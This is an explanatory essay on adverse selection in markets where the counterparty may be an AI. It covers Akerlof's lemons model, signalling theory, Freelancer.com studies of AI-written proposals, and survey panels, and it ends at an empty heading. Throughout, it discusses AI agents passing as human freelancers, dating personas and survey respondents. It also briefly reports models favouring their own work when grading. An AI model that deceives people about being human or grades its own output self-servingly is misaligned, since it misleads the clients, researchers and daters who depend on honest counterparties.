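# Adverse selection in markets where the other party may be an AI

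## How hidden quality can empty a market, and what AI counterparties change

Adverse selection is a market's tendency to attract or keep worse participants and lose better ones when one side cannot see the quality of what the other side offers. Insurers knew early that the people keenest to buy a policy are often the ones most likely to claim on it. The general theory dates from 1970, when the economist George Akerlof published an article about used cars. Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) judged the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

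The same problem now arises in markets where one party may be software. Clients hire freelancers online, researchers pay for survey answers, employers read applications, shoppers read reviews and daters read messages. Each deals with a counterparty (the other side of a deal or match) they may never meet. The counterparty may be an AI-assisted person, who uses AI to write, apply or reply. It may also be an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that acts in the market on its own, whether for someone or under a false identity. Some agents use an AI persona, an invented human whose messages an AI writes. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, whom others could hold responsible for it.

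If buyers cannot tell these apart, then by Akerlof's reasoning honest people may be the ones to leave. Economists have worked out fairly exactly under what conditions this happens.

### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) offers an explanation for why a car loses so much of its price on leaving the showroom. After some months, an owner has a good idea whether the car is sound or a lemon, the American word for a bad one, but a buyer does not. Since buyers cannot tell the two apart, both kinds sell at one price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons. Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but noted that the comparison is imperfect because both parties can presumably see which coins are bad.

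With many grades of quality, the damage can go further. Akerlof imagined a group of owners with *N* cars, whose quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. Above a price of 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

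Buyers who expected every car to be for sale would offer 1.5. At that price, owners of cars better than 1.5 withdraw, the average quality of the remaining cars drops to 0.75, and buyers cut their offer to 1.125. More owners then withdraw, and the offer keeps falling by a quarter each round, to about 0.84 and then about 0.63. Economists call this process market unravelling.

The market empties because one side knows more and the other side is aware of it. Akerlof showed that if owners knew as little as buyers, the cars would sell, and the gain would be half a unit per car, given buyers with enough money. He also used the model to argue that the cost of dishonest trade includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

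This result depends heavily on the figure of 1.5. If buyers valued each car at *k* times its worth to the owner, they would offer *kp*/2, and the market would survive once *k* reached 2. The market collapses completely only when the gains from trade are small relative to the spread in quality. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), an MIT lecture by the economist David Autor, gives a milder example with just two grades of car: a good one worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to its owner, and a lemon worth $1,000 to buyers and $800 to its owner. With 40% lemons, buyers will pay exactly $1,600 and good cars still sell. With 50%, buyers will pay only $1,500, so owners of good cars won't sell, while lemons continue to sell for between $800 and $1,000.

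### The same arithmetic on a job board

On a hypothetical site, clients hire freelancers for small jobs, and some of the freelancers are AI agents passing as human. A human's work is worth $100 to a client, and an agent's is worth $20. Human freelancers leave if the pay drops below $70, because they can earn that elsewhere. Clients cannot tell humans from agents, but they know the share of agents, *s*, and pay the average value of the work, which is 100 − 80*s* dollars.

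| Share of agents | Price clients pay | What human freelancers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | Stay |
| 25% | $80 | Stay |
| 37.5% | $70 | Break even |
| 40% | $68, then $20 | Leave |

When agents make up 25% of the market, the humans stay, but each earns $20 less than the work is worth. That money goes to the agents' principals, who collect $80 for work worth $20. There are three humans to every agent, so the humans' $20 losses add up to the $60 overpayment. Clients break even on average, so the market can look healthy to the company that runs it. At 40%, the price is $68 and the humans leave, and with only agents remaining, the price falls to $20. The price falls gradually as the agents' share rises to the break-even point of 37.5%, then drops by $50 at once just past it.

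The break-even share is the human's margin divided by the quality gap, here (100 − 70)/(100 − 20). It rises as agents' work becomes more valuable. If an agent's work were worth $60, humans would stay until agents made up three quarters of the market. If it were worth $70 or more, the average would not fall below what humans need, whatever the share of hidden agents.

Prices also depend on what clients believe, whether or not it is true. If one freelancer in ten is an agent but clients think it is four in ten, they offer $68 and the humans leave, so a scare about fake freelancers could in principle do as much damage as the fake freelancers. If clients suspect nothing, they keep paying $100, the humans stay, and clients bear the whole loss.

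Real freelancers have different alternatives, so a market can lose some of them without collapsing. Suppose a market has 25 agents and 75 humans, and the humans' walk-away prices are spread evenly from $40 to $90. Clients start by offering $80. The 15 humans who want more than that leave, which raises the agents' share and lowers the offer to about $76, so more humans leave. The offer settles at about $73, by which point a third of the humans have left and 50 remain. With 30 agents, it settles at $60 with only 30 humans left, and with 31, all the humans eventually leave. Those with the best alternatives leave first. If they are also the best workers, which seems likely, average quality falls faster than in this example.

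### Agents can keep arriving

The number of cars in Akerlof's market is fixed. Good ones can drop out, but nobody makes bad cars in order to sell them second-hand. Anyone can copy software at negligible cost, however, so Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an essay on how AI agents may reorganise markets, expect the supply of agents to be "virtually unconstrained". They also expect agents to cut the cost of searching and contracting while adding frictions such as congestion.

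With 60 humans and 20 agents on the job board, agents make up 25% of the market. Adding 16 agents brings their share to the break-even point, and four more bring it to 40%. The principals as a group would do better to stop before 40%, since they lose about $50 a job when the humans leave. But each principal has a reason to add another account, because it barely moves the average and collects $70 or more for work worth $20. The collapse doesn't stop them either, because at a price of $20, an agent that spends $1 on each application still breaks even by winning one job in twenty.

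With free entry, then, a share of agents below the break-even level isn't enough to make a market safe. A market with 10% agents stays safe only if something holds the share there. The number of jobs eventually limits the share, but the cost of opening another convincing account limits it sooner, as does the risk that somebody catches the account and makes the principal pay.

This argument about costs has a weakness, because copying an agent is nearly free but running a capable one may not be. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent's performance can depend on how much computing it gets, in which case its price could rise with the stakes of the deal. An agent that has to get through a live interview or deliver working software costs its principal more than one that fills in a questionnaire. Agents are therefore likely to appear first, and in the largest numbers, where the task is cheap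 to fake.

Hidden quality can hurt good AI agents too. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a study of labour markets made up of agents, treats each agent's ability as hidden from employers, because scores on standard tests are a poor guide to real work. A new agent with no public record may then face low offers however able it is, just as the owner of a good car does. It may also be taken up slowly and get fewer chances to learn on the job.

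### When the price is attention

Everyone who writes to employers or daters competes for their attention. Employers and daters do not pay for each message, so when the pool gets worse, there is no price to fall and more messages go unread.

Suppose a recruiter has time to read 100 applications. If 60 people and 20 agents apply, the recruiter reads them all. If the number of agents grows to 340, the recruiter can't sort the pile without reading it, and so reads only 100 of the 400. About 15 of those are from people, and the other 45 people hear nothing. Applying takes a person as much effort as before, but the chance of being read has fallen to one in four. People with another way in, such as a former colleague at the firm, stop applying this way, and the pile gets worse again. This is Akerlof's mechanism, with the chance of being read in place of the price. Clients on the job board got a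 discount that made up for the agents, but an hour of a recruiter's time costs the same whoever wrote the applications, so the recruiter loses too.

This is possible because applications can multiply much faster than the people who judge them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and the demand for labour, describes candidate volume rising immediately while the number of evaluators is already set. Attention is scarce even in an honest market. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) models markets in which each participant can look into only a few possible partners. Pairing off 99% of people takes about 5 workable opportunities per person, or about 21 if the pairs must also be stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they got. If a quarter of the profiles someone inspects are AI personas, finding 21 real ones means inspecting 28.

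Congestion can also build up when every participant is of good quality. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers overwhelmed by applications because AI has made customised cover letters easy to produce, yet every applicant may be a real, qualified person using AI. The economist Alvin Roth listed congestion among the three failures that any marketplace has to manage. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of AI agents in freight markets, Arnosti and colleagues found in 2021 that too many applications destroy value on matching platforms and that limiting or redirecting them restores it. Showing adverse selection therefore requires evidence that the better participants are the ones leaving or losing out, not just that there are too many applications.

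### When an AI counterparty is not a lemon

A lemon is a counterparty or good worth less than it appears. Plenty of AI agents do not fit the description.

A client who wants a spreadsheet cleaned may care only about the result. If the agent's work is also worth $100, the average value of work on the job board is $100, whatever the mix of humans and agents. Human freelancers may still lose work to agents that charge less than $70, but that is price competition rather than adverse selection, and a rule excluding agents would cost clients money. Sometimes the AI is the better counterparty. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers could do better when an AI interviewed them than when a human did.

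The effect is different when the buyer wants a human. A survey researcher wants people's opinions, and a dater wants to meet a person. An AI agent's replies may be excellent and still be worthless to either of them, and better replies only make the deception last longer. As models improve, the lemons problem should therefore shrink in work like coding, where buyers care about the output, and grow in surveys and dating.

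Adverse selection also requires that the buyer cannot judge quality before paying. A client who tests the delivered code before releasing the fee has little need to know who wrote it. But checking takes time, and a client with 400 proposals to check again faces the problem of limited attention.

Markets have also long used the devices Akerlof listed, which include guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a disappointing firm by no longer buying from it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private devices that make sellers keep their promises without an outside enforcer. In a market for agents, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, reputation both disciplines the agent and informs the employer.

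Guarantees can work even where nobody can judge quality in advance. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. The client does not need to assess the lawyer, because the fee depends on the result. On the job board, a freelancer could charge $100 and promise to return $80 if the work turned out to be worth only $20. A human would keep the $100, while an agent would end up with the $20 its work is worth, so passing as human would earn its principal nothing extra.

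All of these devices depend on the seller still being there tomorrow. A buyer can't get a refund from an account that has vanished, and a bad reputation does no harm to a principal who can open a new account for free. Shahidi and colleagues make the same point about bans, since a banned person can come back with more accounts. Platforms can respond by trusting only accounts with a long record, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because they have none. Akerlof also warned that concentrations of power can develop around institutions of this kind, which tend to be large.

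### Signals, and what happens when AI sends them

Newcomers without a track record have traditionally shown their quality by doing something difficult. Economists call an action a signal if it shows quality because it costs good participants less than bad ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the idea with two groups of workers. Each worker in Group I produces 1, and each worker in Group II produces 2. Education of level *y* costs a Group I worker *y*, in money and effort, and a Group II worker half that. An employer who cannot see productivity pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

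Group I skips the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* is above 1. Group II gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though nobody learns anything from the education in this example. The sorting can be wasteful, because a requirement of 1.9 gives the employer no more information than one of 1.1 but costs Group II about 1.7 times as much.

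Suppose everyone now has an AI tool. If it halves the cost of the signal for both groups, the workable range moves to between 2 and 4. Employers ask for more, Group II spends what it spent before, and the signal still works. If the tool helps only Group I, the weaker group, so that both groups now pay *y*/2, then keeping Group I out takes a requirement above 2 and attracting Group II takes one below 2, so no requirement does both. A signal can therefore become cheaper and still work, but it stops working when it costs everyone the same. A well-written proposal on a site such as Freelancer.com is an obvious candidate for this kind of failure.

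*Performance Manipulation* (2026) reaches the same result in a model of AI-assisted evaluation. Once AI makes the evaluation equally easy for strong and weak candidates, they all perform alike and the employer learns nothing about who is better. This holds only if the evaluation stays the same. When a test made of routine steps no longer distinguishes candidates, giving more weight to creative work can restore the difference.

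Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask what an employer should do if the difference cannot be restored. Their employer sees an applicant's credentials and work history, and has to infer everything else from materials that some applicants can polish more easily than others. The more applicants differ in this skill, the closer the best hiring rule comes to ignoring the materials and using the record alone. Qian and Yu propose a compromise in which the employer directly hires applicants whose records are above a cutoff, and gives some of those below it the option of submitting written work or completing an assignment. They also find that employers may keep demanding such materials after they no longer affect who is hired, and that the burden on applicants can approach the full value of being hired. The result depends on the assumption that, among applicants with equal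 records, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu mention evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which would violate that assumption.

A weaker signal can leave society better off, because signalling takes effort. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) compares the effort that AI saves with the mistakes employers make when they know less. It finds that a less informative market can be better if the effort saved, minus the cost of developing the AI, outweighs those mistakes. Like the other models of AI and signals here, this one is theoretical and does not show which effect is larger in practice.

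### Proving and labelling

Spence distinguished signals, which people can alter, from indices, such as age, which they cannot. Being a person is an index, because no amount of effort turns an AI agent into a person. The only difficulty online is that nobody can see whether a party is a person, so the party has to prove it rather than signal it through effort.

The full-disclosure result is almost the opposite of Akerlof's. When proof of quality is free and believed, everyone but the worst type gives it, and buyers treat silence as bad news. Grossman illustrated this with a seller of boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly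 six. Any vagueness counts against the seller, so he tells the whole truth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a salesman facing a buyer who assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

Autor's lecture gives an example of this chain. Paintings are worth up to $100,000 to their sellers and 50% more to buyers. Suppose appraisals are free, and at first only sellers with paintings worth $75,000 or more get one. The unappraised paintings are then worth $56,250 on average to a buyer, so sellers with paintings worth more than that get an appraisal too. The average drops to about $42,000, which leads more sellers to get appraisals, and the process repeats. If an appraisal costs $5,000, the chain stops early. Only paintings worth at least $10,000 to their sellers are appraised, and the rest don't sell,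 including genuine paintings whose owners wanted to sell them. Similarly, if a badge of personhood cost money, some honest people would go without one and be unable to trade.

Milgrom's conditions are that communication costs nothing, false reports are impossible, and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Proof of personhood, meaning any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person, has to come close to meeting all three. It also proves less than a buyer may want. The job board example assumes that every human does $100 work, but a real badge would show only that a person holds the account, not how well that person works or how much of the work an AI does.

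Disclosure can counter hidden agents if good types prove what they are or if the law requires bad types to label themselves. Grossman made a related distinction between laws that require disclosure and laws that only forbid lying. He showed that where proof is free, forbidding lies is enough, because buyers infer that a silent seller is a bad one.

The two approaches set off opposite reactions, as the job board shows. Each human who gives proof lowers the price for those who haven't. The board again starts with 60 humans and 20 agents at a price of $80. If 30 of the humans prove that they are human, the unproven pool holds 30 humans and 20 agents, so it is 40% agents. The price there falls to $68, and every remaining human has to give proof or leave.

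Suppose that a disclosure rule, a law or platform rule requiring people to declare the use of AI, takes effect and that the principals of 10 agents comply. Those agents earn $20 a job. The unlabelled pool now holds 60 humans and 10 agents, and its price rises to almost $89. Principals who still conceal their agents now gain nearly $69 a job by doing so, up from $60. Each honest label increases this gain, and the rule holds only if the expected fine for concealment exceeds it.

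Good types can include AI agents as well as humans. An agent whose work is sound, and whose principal is known and accountable for it, benefits from showing this, just as a human freelancer benefits from proving they are human. A rule that makes every agent carry the same label gives good agents no way to show the difference.

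## Freelance coding jobs after AI could write the proposals

Freelancer.com is one of the largest websites on which people and firms hire strangers for small digital jobs. An employer posts a description, and freelancers respond with a bid (the price they want) and a short written proposal. The site ranks the responses mostly by reputation and past performance, and the employer picks one freelancer or nobody. Until late 2022, a proposal that addressed the details of the job was decent evidence that somebody had read the description and thought about it, but then AI tools began to write such proposals in seconds.

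Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the site's internal records to compare the market before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with about 2.7 million applications from 212,000 freelancers. All the jobs were fixed-price, with budgets of $30 to $250, and of the kind that take a few hours or days. About 33,000 were from before the release and 28,000 from after.

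The counterparty in this market is a person assisted by AI, who still takes the job and is responsible for it. The employer cannot see how good that freelancer is, which was equally true before ChatGPT. The question is whether AI removed one of the few ways employers had of finding out.

### Scoring proposals and timing their writers

Galdin and Silbert had an AI model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, read over a million proposals, each beside its job description, and answer nine questions about each with a 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had restated the goal of the job or offered a plan that fitted only this job. The other four concerned general quality: relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring marks counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal got zero for tailoring if less than 4%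 of its text differed from another proposal by the same freelancer. On a small sample, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

The measure of effort was the time between a freelancer's first click on the job and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, and half of the timed applications took 42 seconds or less. The signal never took much effort to produce, which helps explain how easily AI could imitate it.

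About 40% of the applications sent before ChatGPT have no usable time. Galdin and Silbert think most of these came from freelancers who read job descriptions through a programming interface, which doesn't record a click. If so, software was already handling part of the bidding before it could write a convincing proposal. They found no sign that the untimed proposals were different, so they treat the missing times as random among freelancers with the same visible traits.

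Among proposals with recorded writing times, those that took longer to write were more tailored to the job before ChatGPT. This was true even among proposals by the same person.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for freelancers who tailored their proposals to the job. Among the applications an employer had probably looked at, judging by clicks, arrival times and rankings, a score one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. An increase of one standard deviation on the five questions about tailoring was worth about $27, compared with about $7 for the four questions about general polish.

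Employers had good reason to care about the score, because across 8,185 hires, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the freelancer finished the job with a five-star rating.

Galdin and Silbert's later sample covers jobs from after March 26, 2024, when the site had offered its own AI writing tool for almost a year. One standard deviation of tailoring was now worth about $15. Scores had also spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value of a single point had fallen by almost two thirds. With reputation, bid, arrival time and country held constant, the increase in five-star completions associated with each point fell from 1.6 percentage points to about 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a link between tailoring and good work as strong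 as the earlier one.

Time spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer see which freelancers had spent that time. Proposals from the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that took longer scored lower.

Employers would still give up $15 for tailoring, which is a little odd given that it had stopped predicting results. They may not have finished adjusting, or they may learn something from tailoring that star ratings don't measure, such as whether the freelancer wants this particular job.

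A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI-written proposals caused all of this. The average job description grew from 93 words to 130, so employers may have been using AI too. They may also have stopped outsourcing jobs that ChatGPT could do.

### The site's own writing tool

A second study, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because only some freelancers had access to an AI writing tool. On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its Plus plan and above a button that drafts a proposal from the job description. Employers could not see who had used it. The study covered 5.5 million applications to about 107,000 web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and compared freelancers with and without access. It measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the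 job description.

GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, which complicates the comparison. Cui and colleagues assumed that any difference in its effect on the two groups had settled within a month.

Using the tool raised the tailoring measure by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance that an employer got in touch by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. This second estimate is shaky because it is reported as significant only at the 10% level, and the effect of having access faded after two months. The estimated effect on job offers was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

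Freelancers who had written the most generic proposals improved the most, which made it harder for employers to tell applicants apart by how well they tailored their proposals. After the AI tool launched, the link between tailoring and hearing from an employer fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer fell by 79%.

Only about 17% of applications after the launch used the tool. Some freelancers were surely using ChatGPT as well, but even a minority of AI-written proposals could have done this damage, because an employer who cannot tell which proposals are AI-written has to discount all the well-tailored ones. In Cui and colleagues' simple model, freelancers without the tool lose both from this discounting and from stiffer competition with those who have it. The discounting is what most resembles Akerlof's account, because freelancers who still write careful proposals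 by hand get less credit for them when others might be using AI.

Employers may not discount AI-written proposals completely. Freelancers sent over 75% of AI drafts within a minute of generating them. When the same freelancer spent about 3.5 minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.6%. Freelancers may spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the editing itself may not explain the difference. If it does, employers were noticing something that neither study's tailoring score measures.

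Galdin and Silbert's data contain a similar puzzle. Among proposals with the same score, bid and reputation, those written with the site's tool did better, by about as much as if the bid had been $23 lower. The drafts may have been good in ways the score doesn't measure, or the paying members who had the tool may have been more serious freelancers.

Theory doesn't settle whether employers will choose worse. In the model from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. Much depends on how evaluators respond to knowing that applicants may use AI. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learn of AI use put more value on good letters written by humans.

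On Freelancer.com, the obvious substitute for a proposal is a freelancer's past reviews. Cui and colleagues conclude that employers began to rely more on reviews, but the shift they measured is small. A freelancer's review ranking became about 5% more predictive of hearing from an employer, and no more predictive of getting an offer. Galdin and Silbert found a bigger change in later data. They estimate that employers valued one standard deviation more reputation as much as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT, and as much as a $46 lower bid in the spring and summer of 2024. The two studies measure reputation differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but this pattern is what we would expect if employers learned slowly.

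### Working back from minutes to ability

None of this shows whether better or worse freelancers were getting the jobs. To answer that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each freelancer has a cost *c*, the least they would accept for the job, and an ability *a*. They choose a bid *b* and an amount of effort *e* to make the following as large as possible:

*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 × exp(*a*))

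*P* is the chance of winning. The first part is the expected profit, and the second is the cost of writing the proposal. The whole analysis depends on Spence's assumption that this cost is lower for more able people.

The site's records show how the chance of winning changes with the bid and the effort, so one can infer a freelancer's cost from their bid. Suppose a freelancer bids $140 and has a 2% chance of winning, and each extra dollar on the bid would cut that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Bidding one dollar more would gain 2 cents on average from the higher price, but lose 0.02% of the profit from the job because of the lower chance of winning. If $140 is the best possible bid, the gain and the loss must be equal, so the profit is $100 and the freelancer's cost is $40.

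The same reasoning gives an estimate of each freelancer's ability. Suppose one more minute on the proposal would raise the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, worth 10 cents when the profit is $100. If one freelancer facing that trade-off stops after half a minute and another after four minutes, the second must find the effort much easier, so the model assigns that person a higher ability.

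By this method, employers valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52, nearly half the typical job price of around $110. The correlation between the tailoring score and ability was 0.55. Country, arrival time and reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers who could no longer judge ability from the proposals had little other information about it.

"Ability" here covers only what shows up as a willingness to put effort into proposals, and the model accounts for the value of a good reputation separately. Freelancers are grouped into 14 combinations of region and arrival time, and in every one, newcomers who have never had a job on the site have higher estimated ability, on average, than freelancers with the best reputations. Perhaps many newcomers are good and a careful proposal was their only way to show it. Or they may just have been keener, since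 a busy freelancer has little reason to spend four minutes on a proposal for a $100 job.

Hired freelancers with higher estimated ability were more likely to finish with five stars, which gives some support to the first reading. But the top fifth in this model is not the same as the best fifth of freelancers on the site.

### The market without proposals

The figures people quote from this study come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert assumed that writing took no effort, so anyone could send a perfect proposal and employers would learn nothing from it. They left everything else as it was before ChatGPT. Employers in the simulation had to choose by bids and visible traits, and they hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The largest drop was for able freelancers with high costs, who were hired 24% less often because they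 had relied on their proposals to justify a higher price.

Yet total surplus, the combined gain to employers and freelancers, fell by only 1%. Freelancers lost 4% of theirs, while employers gained slightly.

Part of the reason is that employers got weaker work but also paid less for it, with the average winning bid down from $108 to $103. Freelancers lost what employers saved, so the lower price didn't change the total much. Less able freelancers also tended to have lower costs, so they gave up less to do the work. And ability had never had much effect on who got hired, because employers were already choosing mostly on price. In the simulated market with proposals, the ablest freelancers among the cheapest fifth had 2.2 times the average chance of getting a job, and the least able had 2.0 times. The ablest among the most expensive fifth had about a third of the average chance.

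The simulation also assumes that proposals carry no information, whereas employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. The 19% and 14% are therefore best read as estimates of where the market would end up if employers stopped learning anything from proposals and nothing replaced them.

### Did the good freelancers leave?

Akerlof's result depends on good sellers withdrawing from the market. The simulation cannot show this, because freelancers arrive at each job at random and everyone who arrives applies. The simulated market becomes less meritocratic because quality is hidden, but it does not unravel, since the pool of applicants stays the same.

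The records can at least show whether the real market behaved like the simulated one.

| | Simulated, without proposals | Observed, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning bid | Down 4.9% | Down 4.6% |
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | Down 1.5% | Down 3% |
| Share of jobs completed | Not modelled | Down 1% |
| Applications per job | Fixed | Up from 29 to 63 |
| Hires from the top fifth for ability | Down 19% | Not measured |

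The close match on winning bids is weak evidence. Winning and losing bids fell by about the same percentage, and twice as many applicants would push prices down even if every employer could judge quality perfectly.

The volume of trade is more informative, because an unravelling market loses trade. The sample has about 1,440 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 1,380 after, and employers filled almost the same share in both periods. Cui and colleagues also found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, though their data end five months after the tool arrived.

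The cheapest bid won 16.4% of the jobs that employers awarded, down from 23.7%. This seems to contradict the simulation, because the cheapest bid should win more often if employers can no longer judge quality. The increase in bidders can account for the drop. If the cheapest bidder keeps the same advantage over each rival, its chance of winning falls roughly in proportion as the number of rivals grows. The number of applications that employers probably looked at rose from about 12 per job to 17, which alone would lower the share from 23.7% to 16.6%. If we count every application, including those no employer opened, the share should have dropped to 11%, so on that basis the cheapest bid did better than expected.

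This calculation is rough because it ignores ties and the differences between crowded and quiet jobs. But Galdin and Silbert also estimated directly how much bidding an extra dollar lowers a freelancer's chances, and found almost the same effect in both periods. So the fall from 23.7% to 16.4% is not evidence that employers cared less about price, nor does it confirm the fiercer price competition in the simulation.

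Freelancers with at least one previous job on the site account for over 70% of the extra applications. Their applications rose from about 25 per job to 50, while newcomers' rose from about 4 to 13. Newcomers' share of all applications grew from 12.5% to 20.7%. As a group, experienced freelancers stayed on the site and applied to far more jobs.

The chance that any one application would succeed fell by 55%, so freelancers had to send more than twice as many to get the same amount of work. Each application lowered everyone else's chances, which is congestion rather than adverse selection.

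The gains from trade were also large for most freelancers, unlike in Akerlof's example. The average freelancer's estimated cost is $46, well below the typical winning bid. More than a quarter of freelancers have negative estimated costs, meaning they would pay to get the job, presumably because a good review leads to later work. A $5 drop in price gives a reason to quit only to those whose costs were already near the going rate.

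Writing a proposal costs only cents in the model, so a freelancer with poor odds may as well keep applying. The freelancers most likely to have left are those with better-paid work elsewhere, and they could have gone without much effect on the totals. Researchers could check which of the freelancers whose ability the model estimated before ChatGPT were still bidding in 2024, but neither study reports this. The evidence from Freelancer.com therefore supports the first half of Akerlof's argument, that buyers lost information about quality, but the second half, that better sellers then leave, remains untested.

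Good newcomers are probably hurt the most. In the simulation, employers hire newcomers 6.7% less often and freelancers with the best reputations 2.2% more often. In the real data, reputation also becomes more valuable, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A good freelancer who wins no jobs in their first month and leaves the site is the kind of loss Akerlof described, but in the records they look like any other beginner who quit.

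Galdin, who teaches at the Tuck business school, suggests some ways around this in the school's article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Employers could run live interviews and tests for higher-value jobs, or hire someone for the first 10% of a job and see how it goes. A paid trial lets a newcomer with no reviews show good work. But it takes the employer time, and somebody still has to decide who gets the trial when, as Galdin describes, around 60 applications arrive within a few minutes. It also relies on the first tenth of the job being a fair sample of the rest.

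### When software can do the job as well

The data end in July 2024, when freelancers on the site used AI mainly to win work. AI models have since become much better at doing the work itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing them on its own work, which is closer to a paid job than most benchmarks are. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and graders judge their work as they would a person's. In October 2026 the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

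The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of both earlier models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

For a freelance site, the contractor's standard is the relevant one. Epoch's tasks are also not typical of the coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample. Many of those jobs are small changes to a website, which a model that falls short as a researcher may do well. In that case, an AI agent selling the work is not a lemon. The risk of adverse selection is in jobs where the agent's work looks finished but isn't.

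Telling the two apart takes expertise. Epoch's graders were checking the kind of work they do themselves, but people who hire a programmer for $100 often do so because they can't program. Asking another AI to check may not help much, since Hong found that in research tasks the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

As far as the two studies document, Freelancer.com's own part in this has been to supply AI to freelancers. By October 2025 its writing tool came with every membership costing $10 a month or more, and employers still could not see who had used it. An AI agent that sold its own work there would be subject to the same safeguards as a person. Employers can pay in stages, leave reviews, and take disputes to the site for a fee, although the site requires only that work be "satisfactory".

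Reviews protect employers less than they seem to, because they belong to the account, whoever or whatever does the work. A freelancer with years of good ratings could hand the next job to an AI agent without the employer knowing. Employers have still been putting more weight on reputation, because AI cannot write a past record.

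## Paid surveys that AI agents can answer

People on Freelancer.com used AI mainly to win work that they then did themselves, but an AI agent can entirely replace a worker on a paid survey panel, where the work is giving answers. A panel is a company with a pool of people who fill in questionnaires or do other small online tasks for money. Prolific, one of the best known, is aimed at academic researchers. Its older rival, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026).

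### What a survey answer is worth

The buyers include psychologists, economists, public health researchers, political campaigns and companies that need human judgements to train AI. Most of them want to learn something about people. If a survey asks whether respondents trust their doctor, an agent's answer is useless to these buyers, however well written, because the agent has no doctor. For some small tasks, such as typing out the text in a photograph, only accuracy matters.

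Worthless answers also make the genuine ones less useful. A researcher might show two groups different messages and compare their opinions. If a share *s* of the answers comes from agents that ignore the message, the measured difference shrinks to 1 − *s* times its true size. The sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the researcher needs about 1/(1 − *s*)² times as many answers. That is 23% more if agents give 10% of the answers, and almost three times as many if they give 40%.

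On the job board described earlier, an agent's work was still worth $20. If it had been worth nothing, the break-even share of agents would have been 30% instead of 37.5%.

### An agent that passes the checks

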